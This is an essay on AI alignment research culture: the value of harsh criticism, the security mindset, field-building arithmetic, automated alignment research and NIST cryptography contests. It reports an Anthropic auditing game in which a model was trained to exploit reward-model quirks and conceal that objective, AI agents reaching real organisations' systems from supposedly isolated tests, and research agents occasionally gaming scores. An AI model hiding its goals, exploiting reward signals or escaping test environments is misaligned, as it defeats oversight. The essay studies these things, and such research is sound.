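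NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth reproduced such a long, slow leak in zero gravity.

Part of Christiano's reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is that AI developers can first learn by repeatedly testing and correcting weaker models. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he never denied this, and that his question is whether people will learn *enough*. Several commenters under the 2026 post concluded that the real disagreement is over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. Stories about space probes can't settle that question. One commenter observed that both sides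 in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins.

Christiano's reply also leaves plenty of work for critics. He expects that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He therefore thinks answering some of the biggest questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. In 2022 he also thought no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision, and that revision requires someone to notice what is wrong.

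Repeated correction can also hide problems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues this about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters consistently overlook some kind of mistake, training will favour answers that contain it. Developers who keep training until they see no problems may end up with a model that still has problems they can't detect.

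It is also uncertain how often failures will be permanent. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a badly aligned AI might cheat on its tasks or apply its training clumsily without scheming to seize power, in which case people could still correct it. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached real organisations' systems. This showed that developers had relied on untested assumptions, but people were still able to investigate the failure.

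*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that both theoretical and experimental plans lack some of the feedback they need, and that researchers must learn to iterate on the full problem so that each step into the dark is smaller. This seems better than choosing between experiments and criticism. Since a failure could be unrecoverable, there is strong reason to attack a method before it controls a system that could take over, but not to stop the programmer's experiments on a small model.

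### Why designers miss their own mistakes

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks that most designers can't attack their own designs well, though in principle they could. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), he describes opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail to the company, which would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that you could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

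The *security mindset* is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail before asking whether it works. Engineers usually think about how to make things work, and Schneier says they can get so absorbed in this that they miss how someone might make those things fail.

Schneier has also often warned that anyone, from an amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a code "that he himself can't break". In *Schneier's Law*, he says the mistake is to treat this as evidence that nobody else can break it either. Charles Babbage complained of the same overconfidence in 1864. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted a more recent example from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. In college, Zimmermann invented a scheme that he thought even intelligence agencies couldn't crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

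Even outside reviewers can give a designer false confidence. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, recalls a client with no training in cryptography who wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours in the contract, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off, because the algorithm might still be flawed but any flaw was no longer obvious, and the client now had a written analysis to show to buyers.

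Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of designs are sound and a 40-hour review finds the flaw in 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 sound ones and 180 unsound ones pass, so only about 36% of the designs that pass are sound. That share could be even lower if designers may keep revising until the same reviewers find nothing, because this selects for flaws those reviewers miss. RLHF can go wrong in much the same way when raters have blind spots.

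In the 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky splits the security mindset into two skills. Someone with *ordinary paranoia* imagines attacks and blocks each one. To protect a file of passwords, this person might encrypt it, hide the key, encrypt that key, and hide the second key. But an attacker who can read the whole disk will probably find all the keys, so extra keys add little safety. Someone with the deeper skill looks for an assumption to remove. The computer can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets it check a password but not recover it. Reading the file no longer gives an attacker the passwords, so safety depends much less on keeping the file secret.

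Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that might improve itself overnight. He argues that developers should have it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, rather than estimate how fast it could improve and trust someone to press a button in time. This plan may still fail, but it doesn't depend on a guess about speed.

The programmer could likewise respond to her ten objections with ten extra rules, or she could look for an assumption that several of them challenge, such as the assumption that raters can recognise a harmful suggestion. The second approach is more useful, and a good critic can help her find that assumption. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel, Coral says that a clever ordinary paranoid might secure a simple internet system by looking up the usual defences. She thinks the problem is much more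 serious when a system is so new that its designers have to invent their own best practices.

In Yudkowsky's account, Coral says that many people may never acquire the deeper skill, and struggles to explain how anyone could learn or teach it. This is a weakness because it leaves no easy way to check who has the skill. Schneier is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks the mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, but praises a University of Washington course in which students looked for weaknesses in everyday systems. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and asked whether a thief could do the same.

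Critics can also overrate their own work. Anyone can think of an objection that he can't answer himself, but someone else may be able to answer it. Critics may also forget that later researchers can carry out the same idea differently, which was part of Christiano's complaint about Yudkowsky. Showing that the programmer's version fails is enough to stop people from relying on it, but a critic who says nobody should work on the idea needs a reason to think the flaw will survive later attempts to fix it.

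### Criticism by argument and by demonstration

When someone tells Schneier that a system is secure, he wants to know what that person has broken. Cryptographers can answer because they can often break a code publicly. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) quotes researchers who attacked the encryption in a protocol for smart electricity grids. Their basic attack recovered the secret key with 13 queries. A more sophisticated one needed four queries and about 2²⁵ (34 million) simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do very quickly. Recovering the key showed that the attack worked, regardless of the researchers' reputation or manners.

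They had criticised the protocol *by demonstration*, meaning they showed it failing. Critics can also work *by argument*, giving reasons to expect a failure that nobody has yet produced, as ARC's breakers and the programmer's nine critics did.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave a good example of harsh criticism in 2025, when they tested sparse autoencoders, a method they had spent a lot of time on themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second neural network that is trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally means something people can recognise. Many researchers hoped such features would help them detect dangerous behaviour. The team tested whether the features helped identify requests with harmful intent, including kinds of request that hadn't appeared in training.

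They compared the features with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier using a single feature couldn't fit its training data. Classifiers using more features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Because of these results, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Transformer reported that the company was pulling back from some of its wider work on the inner mechanisms of models.

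This was strong evidence against using the features for that job, but it didn't show that they were useless. In the same year, they were among the tools that helped teams succeed in an exercise at Anthropic called an *auditing game*. Researchers there had secretly trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed quirks. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

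Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model for up to three days. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and they all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find the objective.

The game tested the auditors rather than the model, since the organisers already knew the answer. It suggests that critics need more access to a model than a chat window gives them. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents describing the judges' quirks. An objective that arose by accident might not be described in the training data, so the three successes don't show that auditors could find one.

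Demonstrations have practical advantages for a field that worries about discouraging builders. The critic has to do substantial work, which narrows the gap between her effort and the author's. The author gets a case she can reproduce, and everyone can see whether her next version fixes it. A demonstration is also a kind of building. DeepMind's researchers had to train sparse autoencoders to find out what was wrong with them, and Anthropic's had to make a model with a hidden objective.

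Researchers can demonstrate failures only in systems they can access, and the permanent failures that worry Yudkowsky would come from systems that nobody should build just to see what happens. For those failures, critics have to rely on arguments, ideally ones that lead to predictions about weaker models. For example, a commenter who thinks that the programmer's raters will approve harmful suggestions could write a few and ask people to rate them. If the raters reject them all, the objection could still be right, since a cleverer AI might write better ones, but the commenter should be less confident in it.

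### Signs that criticism is scarce

If alignment designs need determined attackers, the field may have too few of them. Someone who had worked in grantmaking wrote on the EA Forum that effective altruism's few funders tend to agree with one another, so upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban from nearly all senior positions. The writer knew many of these funders and respected most of them, but was still nervous around them. The writer thought that the people who could give the best criticism generally stay quiet, while the loud critics have less to lose and often know less.

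Criticism from funders is awkward too. They rarely say anything bad about an organisation in public and usually just decline to fund it, which tells the applicant very little. A commenter added that people in charge can misread silence, because if their close colleagues feel safe disagreeing with them, they may conclude that everyone does.

These are one person's impressions and some readers' reactions, and other accounts contradict them. A blogger who writes sharp criticism of EA commented that the movement regularly invited him to speak and its members read his longer pieces closely. He found them more open than many academic communities. But he said he was speaking only for himself, and a visiting critic doesn't depend on the next grant the way a small research group does. McLean, too, found more opposition to the standard views among his 17 experts than he had expected, and thought outsiders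 might underestimate how divided the field was. Perhaps some of this disagreement comes out in interviews but not in published criticism.

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics tried to fill part of the gap by publishing long evaluations of AI safety organisations. They began with Redwood Research, which they thought had too few experienced machine-learning researchers and too little contact with the wider research community. They then evaluated Conjecture, where Shimi had run Refine, and were considerably harsher, though they took the company's youth into account. They thought that all of its public research together fell short of the standard for a workshop paper, and that it shouldn't receive more funding until it had dealt with their main concerns.

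The critics sent Conjecture a draft of their evaluation and published its response with the final version. Conjecture acknowledged some but not all of the criticisms. It had already admitted that its research team was inexperienced and that it had put too much effort into one of its best-known posts. Conjecture thought it had spent too much time making its work polished and easy to follow, while the critics found many of its posts hard to understand.

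The evaluation gave reasons, discussed particular pieces of research and suggested improvements, so Conjecture and its funders could use much of it. But the critics also made serious complaints about the company's conduct that relied on confidential sources, and they conceded that this made it difficult for Conjecture to respond. Anonymity may be the only way to get criticism from people who fear for their careers, but readers then can't check who is speaking or what they stand to gain. Anonymous criticism works much better when it is about published research, which anyone can read.

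Transformer argues more broadly that AI safety research is insular. It says researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners, and many publish on their own forums, so their ideas get too little scrutiny from people who don't already share their assumptions. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with strong ties to EA, had put more than $205 million into AI safety since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so at least one grantee was willing to criticise its funder's circle in public.

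On research quality, the article quotes a team who compared studies of scheming by AI systems with research on ape language 50 years earlier, which they saw as a warning that researchers can see what they expect to see. They noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers on scheming. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Researchers who expected a refusal sometimes didn't start the project.

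Several readers of Transformer disputed the charge. One said that most participants in MATS publish at a main conference and that the UK's AI Security Institute had made a big effort to involve academics. Another thought the critique was a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond the rationalist and EA communities, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. These replies show that the field has more outside contact than it used to, but not that outsiders examine its central assumptions, which the security argument requires.

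Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeated the charge in April 2026, but it is mainly about the field's failure to involve the public. It cites a survey of 17 experts that appears to be McLean's, so it adds little independent evidence that research gets too little criticism. A larger public movement might give the field more political influence, but most of its members couldn't judge whether a sparse autoencoder works.

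### The kinds of criticism the argument supports

The security argument supports criticism from people who gain nothing if the design succeeds, have enough access to test it, and attack the assumptions its safety depends on. The argument is strongest for methods that developers are about to rely on in powerful systems.

"Harsh" can mean demanding or unpleasant. The argument gives good reasons to demand a lot of a design, but an insult doesn't make a flaw easier to find. Schneier's first question to someone who claims a system is secure is "Who the hell are you?" He could learn just as much by politely asking which systems they have broken.

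Some true criticisms will hurt however politely the critic puts them. When Coral says that many people, possibly including Amber, will never learn the deeper security skill, Amber calls this terribly impolite. Coral replies that it may be, but whether it is untrue is a separate question. A rule against discouraging anyone would forbid such remarks even when they were correct, and the security argument gives us good reason to reject it. Critics should be free to say that a method will fail and that people could die if they rely on it.

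Even correct criticism is useless if nobody acts on it. Yudkowsky mentions that French leaders in the 1930s ignored war games suggesting that Germany might attack through the Ardennes forest, as it did in 1940. A commenter on the same post described a similar failure before the Chernobyl disaster. By this account, at least two people had independently worked out how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control system didn't display a value the operators needed to do this. The warnings were in classified reports, and harsher wording wouldn't have changed that.

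## How recruiting and strategy work grows, and when it should stop

A field needs people who build methods and people who criticize them, and it gets less of both kinds of work if its most capable members spend their time recruiting. If the programmer with ten objections drops her plan, takes a job running courses and brings in two researchers as good as she would have been, she doubles what she could have done alone. People call this the multiplier argument for field-building. The same argument applies equally to her two recruits, who could each bring in two more people instead of doing research.

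### Long chains and Club Club

Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, accepted the multiplier argument and gave money to meta-work, but he warned EA against taking it too far. He was writing about charity in general. One plan, a form of which he had funded himself, goes like this:

1. Donors pay someone to find volunteer mentors.
2. The mentors advise new EA groups at universities.
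3. The groups bring students into EA.
4. The students graduate and earn good salaries.
5. They give part of their income to effective charities.

Nobody in need benefits until step 5, and the plan fails if any step does. Wildeford gave no probabilities, so suppose that each step doubles the impact of the money if it works, and works 60% of the time independently of the others. Compared with giving straight to the charities, the expected impact is

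(2 × 0.6)⁵ ≈ 2.5

but the chance that the plan has any impact at all is only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

On these numbers, a donor who can fund many unrelated chains should still prefer them to giving directly. But this conclusion depends heavily on the 60% estimate. If the true figure is 50%, the chain does no better on average than giving directly, and at 40% it does a third as well. Since 92% of chains achieve nothing even when the estimate is right, a donor would have to see many chains fail before noticing that it was too high.

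Wildeford also worried that recruiters would recruit more recruiters. At college he had joked about a "Club Club", whose meetings would all be about advertising the club and keeping its members. If the student groups taught that setting up student groups was the best thing to do, the groups would multiply and no charity would receive anything.

He didn't think EA had got that far. He wanted plans to get more scrutiny the further they were from direct impact, and he aimed to split his own donations evenly between meta-work and direct work. He also thought good direct work attracts people by itself. GiveWell, which researches charities, did little marketing, but its research brought in many donors and a large foundation.

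### How much meta-work EA was doing

Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that everybody already agreed a movement shouldn't consist entirely of meta-work, and asked where the balance stood. He estimated that EA spent less than 5% of its resources on meta-work and should spend 10–20%. If the whole movement copied Wildeford's even split, it would do ten times as much meta-work as it did then. Todd's own job was meta-work, but a reader who added up organisations' budgets also got about 5%, with $3.2 million for meta-work and $62 million for direct work.

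The two men were partly counting different things. Todd included research into which causes matter most and marketing for particular causes, while Wildeford mainly meant promoting EA in general. Todd also thought meta-work looked more popular than it was, because people at EA events like it more than the average donor does. That is probably true, but they are the ones choosing between research and recruiting. A movement could spend 95% of its money on mosquito nets while most of its most enthusiastic members worked on recruitment.

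Stefan Schubert objected to the idea of a meta trap in a comment on Wildeford's post. He pointed out that most people once produced food, and most now work on things like improving food production or the skills of the people who improve it. Progress came with this shift, although some critics always said the new jobs weren't real work. Schubert thought people were biased against indirect work because its effects are harder to see.

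This history is a good reason not to dismiss work for being indirect. But someone who designs a better plough is building a tool, which is object-level work, and learns at the next harvest whether it works. A recruiter may wait years to learn whether a recruit was worth having. The comparison therefore supports building software and tests for other researchers much better than it supports Club Club.

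### Misleading success rates

A year later, Rohin Shah, who was then coordinating local EA groups, said in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (2016) that most meta organisations deserved more money than they had. But he feared that they would eventually get too much, because donors judged them by flattering ratios.

In his example, Alice hears about EA from a local group, attends a workshop, gets careers advice and takes two pledges to give money away. Five organisations each spent $1,000 on her, and she now does an extra $2,000 worth of good. Each organisation can truthfully say that she wouldn't have done this without it, so each reports $2 of good for every $1 spent. But together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 of good. The numbers are invented, but an AI safety researcher may well have taken an online course, attended a fellowship and used a shared office, and the organisations behind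 all three could count the same person.

Organisations also tend to publish their average results, but a new donation funds whatever they would do next. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, claimed a return of 104:1, or 6:1 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah would not have been surprised if, on the pessimistic assumptions, the next dollar spent raised less than a dollar. Similarly, a fellowship that has already taken the ten best applicants can expect less from the eleventh than its average result suggests.

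Targets can also go wrong at every link in the chain. A team that counts large student groups might encourage groups to hold big speaker events and count every attendee as a member. A group that counts pledges might offer free food and then press people to sign. The figures at the top of the chain can then mean very little, even if everyone is honest.

Todd answered that credit can legitimately add up to more than 100% and that small organisations often become more efficient as they grow. Shah conceded that he should have mentioned the second point. Todd also asked for evidence that these problems were happening, which Shah's post mostly didn't provide.

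Shah thought the risk of total failure was smaller than Wildeford suggested, because one meta organisation usually supports many others. Suppose the person who finds mentors succeeds 60% of the time and then helps 20 student groups, whose remaining four steps work or fail independently. The chance that at least one group leads to donations is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)²⁰] ≈ 56%

instead of 8%. If all 20 groups teach from the same bad course, though, they will probably fail together.

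He wasn't worried about Club Club either. He argued that every meta organisation helps some other organisation, and that the chain always ends at one that does direct work. A reader replied that, even if this is true, people learn more from direct work than from meta-work. The reader asked whether EA would be better off in ten years with people who had spent the decade on meta-work or with a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer.

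### When to stop recruiting

Wildeford compared meta-work to sharpening an axe before chopping down a tree. If you know how many hours you have, you can work out when to start chopping.

Suppose that *N* people have *T* years until a deadline, after which their research can no longer help. They all recruit for the first *s* years, and the workforce grows at a continuous rate *g*. Then everyone, including the recruits, does research until the deadline. The total research, in person-years, is

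*N* *e*<sup>*gs*</sup> (*T* − *s*)

Recruiting for slightly longer increases the workforce at a proportional rate of *g*, but uses up the remaining time at a proportional rate of 1/(*T* − *s*). The total is greatest when these are equal, which gives

*T* − *s* = 1/*g*

So people should stop recruiting 1/*g* years before the deadline. If the deadline is already closer than that, they shouldn't recruit at all.

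Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the number of researchers deployed in the field grows by 25% a year. This makes *g* = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22, so 1/*g* is about 4.5 years. With ten years left, the field should recruit for five and a half years, then do research for four and a half. That yields about 15 person-years of research for each original member, compared with 10 if nobody recruits. With three years left, it should not recruit. For each original member, a year of recruiting would leave 1.25 people with two years each, or 2.5 person-years, while starting research immediately would give 3.

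Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require much faster growth. The table shows how faster growth would change the rule.

| Growth per year | Growth over eight years | Years before the deadline to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 6 times | 4.5 |
| 1.33 times | 10 times | 3.5 |
| 1.5 times | 26 times | 2.5 |
| 1.78 times | 100 times | 1.7 |

With a three-year deadline, recruiting pays only if the field grows more than about 1.4 times a year.

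Because nobody knows the real deadline, a field can keep postponing research indefinitely. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that time runs out. Recruiting for a year before starting research multiplies the workforce by 1.25 and the chance of still having time by 0.9. Because 1.25 × 0.9 ≈ 1.13, another year of recruiting looks better than starting now. But if the risk is still 10% next year, the calculation will come out the same, and nobody ever starts. The field would then be Club Club even though everyone in it intends to do research eventually, so Shah was probably too quick to dismiss the possibility. Setting a date for starting research in advance would prevent this, as would keeping some people on research throughout. Wildeford quotes Jeff Kaufman, another EA donor, who doubted that a movement designed to grow could later become one designed to help.

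### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that everybody recruits or nobody does. Real fields do both at once, and this changes the answer a great deal. Suppose a share *f* of the staff can produce all the growth while the others do research. With *R* years left, recruiting is worthwhile as long as

*gR* > *f*

because the field gives up a share *f* of its current research to gain new people at rate *g*, each of whom has *R* years of research ahead. If recruiting takes everyone, *f* is 1 and they should stop 4.5 years before the deadline, as before. If it takes only 10% of the staff, they can go on until about five months before. With three years left, recruiting pays as long as it occupies less than about two-thirds of the field.

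Several other omissions have the opposite effect. New researchers need mentors, who are often the people whose own research is most valuable, so *f* should be the share of research lost rather than the share of staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, describes a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. Recruits also take time to become useful, so if training takes a year, recruiting has to stop a year earlier.

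When people warn that fast growth will dilute the field with weaker recruits, Kidd answers that grantmakers and the more advanced programmes can set high standards. Habryka replied that some of the people they reject will stay, feel that the field owes them something, and learn to look like good candidates, which makes everyone harder to judge. Kidd hadn't felt much pressure of this kind at MATS.

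Finally, some of those who joined would have come without a recruiter. They may have read about AI in the news or wanted a well-paid job at an AI company. Suppose that recruiting causes only half of the growth, that the average recruit does half as much useful research as an existing member, and that training takes a year. If recruiting still costs 10% of the field's research, the time to stop is

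1 + 0.1/(0.22 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8 years

before the deadline, compared with five months without those corrections. With three years left, recruiting is barely worth doing. These figures are guesses, but they show that the answer depends mainly on how much research time recruiting uses and how many people would have come anyway. A commenter on Kidd's post made the related point that multiplier effects are "easy to overestimate".

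### Working out which research would be enough

Strategy work tries to move people already in the field to more useful projects rather than add new people, so the stopping rule doesn't apply to it. If six people out of 600 leave research for strategy, they have to make the other 594 about 1% more useful to break even. This seems easy if many researchers are working on things that won't help, provided those researchers listen.

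In 2026 one alignment researcher argued that almost nobody gets paid to find out what work would be enough to solve alignment. The main exception was the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts about AI. Otherwise, people do this in their spare time, while applying for grants, or inside funding organisations and AI companies. Applicants have a reason to make their projects sound good, and companies have little reason to publish their thinking. The researcher guessed that about 0.1% of alignment funding went to the question. They wanted funders to support more people who would predict how dangerous AI systems are likely to be built and used, then work out which research would help. The idea came from a donor who said they might give more to alignment if they could tell what was useful. The researcher disclosed that their own recent work was of this kind.

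Some readers thought that more money would attract the wrong people. One said that researchers who get stuck on the hard parts of alignment often turn to strategy because it feels easier. A vague idea about the field can last longer than one about an algorithm, which usually fails when somebody tries to use it. A member of an alignment team said they already spent a lot of time asking what would solve the problem, and that the clearest answers came from trying things. Another reader doubted that a strategist could settle which research method was better without relying on the same kind of judgement that researchers already use.

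The researcher replied that some of the best writing on what makes alignment hard came from people who had the money and time to think about it for years. The reader who had warned about people getting stuck agreed that it was reasonable to pay someone who understood the problem deeply, but wouldn't hire recent graduates of a training programme to do this work. Their disagreement is fairly small, and it suggests that a funder should begin with a few experienced people.

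Funders can also respond to uncertainty by putting off the choice. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, a member of one funder's staff calls investing in people one of the most robust bets available while strategy remains so unclear. People can change direction when a better plan appears, but if nobody works on one, the same argument will justify training another group next year.

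Getting researchers to use strategy work may be harder than paying for it. Kidd says MATS has tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and participants have generally shown less interest in them than in its seminars. One researcher who spent a lot of time thinking about strategy while entering the field said it left them mainly "stressed, confused, and demotivated". They found it hard to get excited about a project while constantly wondering whether it would be useless or even harmful. They thought they had learned something from the experience and might be a better researcher now, but suggested that some people could leave strategy to others.

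This was the experience of one person who stayed in the field, so it is weak evidence of how common the reaction is. It fits the earlier arithmetic on pessimism, in which a small drop in someone's estimate of success is enough to stop an attempt. A newcomer probably needs to know why their project might matter and what would show that it doesn't, but doesn't need to reconsider the whole field every month.

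### Staff, money and results

The best public count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, shows that the number of researchers has risen since 2022. It compares its estimate of full-time equivalent staff with one its author made that year. If meta-work were drawing people away from research, the number might have fallen instead.

| Staff | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 |
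| Technical share of the total | 75% | 55% |

So technical work doubled in three years, but its share of the field fell.

The non-technical group consists mostly of people in AI policy, governance and advocacy, including 50 at the European AI Office, who work on regulating AI rather than recruiting for research, so its size is not a count of meta-workers. The technical group includes 83 staff at MATS, Constellation, Apart Research, PIBBSS and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which Kidd calls field-building organisations. Without them, about 520 technical staff remain, still far more than in 2022. BlueDot, which runs courses, and 80,000 Hours appear in neither list.

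The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is probably partly due to better counting. Of the 489 people in the detailed table, 294 work at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier, but the 2022 estimate for all non-technical staff was 100. Those organisations could have nearly tripled in size, but the author says the new count includes more organisations than the old one. The evidence for growth in technical staff is stronger, because about 240 of them work at organisations founded in 2023 or later.

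All these figures are rough. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. Another noticed that the author kept revising past figures upwards and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%.

Even an accurate count couldn't show how many researchers there would have been with more or less recruiting. People who hire for the field also describe shortages that don't fit the complaint. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* says that programme managers, field-builders and people who can run organisations are among the hardest to find, while newcomers have strong incentives to pursue research fellowships even when research doesn't suit them. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads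 and funders in late 2025 and found that employers were extremely selective and turned away promising candidates.

Money is harder to sort by type of work than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders with figures, many of them best guesses from public information. But a funder's total doesn't show how much went to recruiting, and a single grant to a fellowship may pay for both training and research. The 5% that Todd and his reader calculated was for EA charities in 2014, so it can't be used as an estimate for AI safety today.

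The staff counts also don't measure results. Twice as many researchers could produce twice as many useful findings, or the new researchers could mostly repeat existing work. Counting papers would help only a little, since a short paper that ends a mistaken line of research may be worth more than a dozen that continue it. The safest conclusion is that object-level work has grown, other kinds of work have probably grown faster, and nobody has shown how much useful research resulted.

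### Cheaper building and testing

The number of researchers in a field may soon be a poor guide to how much building it can do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that invent and test ways to correct faults in other models. The paper came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, which shows how one programme can both train people and produce research.

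They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After an automated check of its code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could see one another's results and build on them for up to 48 hours.

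The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If training raises a model from 60% to 80% on a test, the method gets a score of 0.5. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. They also kept one test hidden from the agents. For each of the ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on this hidden test, and the methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

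For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The check that training hadn't damaged the model was also fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by around 10 points or more for half of them, but these drops passed the check because the test was too small to rule out chance.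 The agents cheated in about 2% of their attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score, but none of the reported methods involved cheating.

Even so, the difference in cost is large. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost up to $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors they used for training, and they also tested their ideas. An earlier study, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in 2026, likewise found that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

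If this continues, the programmer may be able to test a piece of her plan in a weekend instead of over 150 hours of evenings. She would have much less reason to drop it because of ten objections, and her critics could run a test instead of writing a comment. The same trend would also weaken the case for recruiting people who would mainly run many similar experiments. The people MATS interviewed already thought automation was raising the standard a human researcher has to meet.

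But the agents need a score they can try to improve. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten faults with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The programmer's agents could find a training method that makes her raters happier with an AI's suggestions, but she still wouldn't know whether the raters were missing something. Someone has to design a test for that, and agents that reduce the work of passing existing tests don't make it easier to design.

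## How cryptographers build and break in public contests

Cryptographers avoid part of this difficulty by agreeing in advance what counts as breaking a scheme, then inviting anyone to break it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used public contests to choose a standard cipher and a standard hash function. In December 2016 it began one for post-quantum cryptography.

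When you open your bank's website, your browser and the bank agree on a secret key over a line anyone could be tapping, and the bank proves its identity with a digital signature. Both steps rely on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could solve them. They could then impersonate you on WhatsApp, show you fake web pages and send you malicious software updates, as IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* explains. Post-quantum cryptography is the search for replacements that run on today's computers and withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers.

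### The procedure

NIST's contests go roughly like this:

1. NIST publishes its criteria. Security matters most, then speed and size, then qualities such as simplicity and freedom from patents.
2. Teams submit complete schemes. For its later signature contest, NIST required a written specification, working code, test cases with known answers, a statement about patents, and a summary of the known attacks with their estimated costs.
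3. NIST checks that each entry is complete and suitable. It doesn't yet judge whether the scheme is secure.
4. NIST posts the entries online and anyone can attack them. Teams may make small changes between rounds, but they can't start again with a new design.
5. After a year or more, NIST decides which schemes go through and publishes a report.
6. After several rounds, it chooses schemes to standardise.

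The criteria include an exact definition of a break. For signatures, NIST lets the attacker obtain valid signatures on any messages, and the attacker wins by then forging a signature on a message the owner never signed. NIST also sets five levels of strength. At level 1, the best attack must take more computation than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) explains that NIST left open how to weigh memory, time and quantum hardware against each other, so experts could still disagree about whether a scheme reached its claimed level. But these disputes were about how strong a scheme was, and NIST could respond by moving it down a level.

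### Two contests in numbers

In 2022 NIST announced a second contest, for signatures only, because most of the signature schemes it had just chosen relied on the same kind of mathematics.

| Stage | Main contest | Signature contest |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 82 (2017) | 50 (2023) |
| Accepted for round one | 69 (2017) | 40 (2023) |
| Round two | 26 (2019) | 14 (2024) |
| Round three | 15 (2020) | 9 (2026) |
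| Chosen after round three | 4 (2022), with 4 more kept for a fourth round | Round three should last until about 2028 |

The four winners in 2022 were Kyber, for agreeing on keys, and the signature schemes Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. NIST issued standards based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ (Encryption Consulting, 2026) in August 2024. In March 2025 it selected HQC, one of the four schemes it had kept for further study, as a backup for Kyber.

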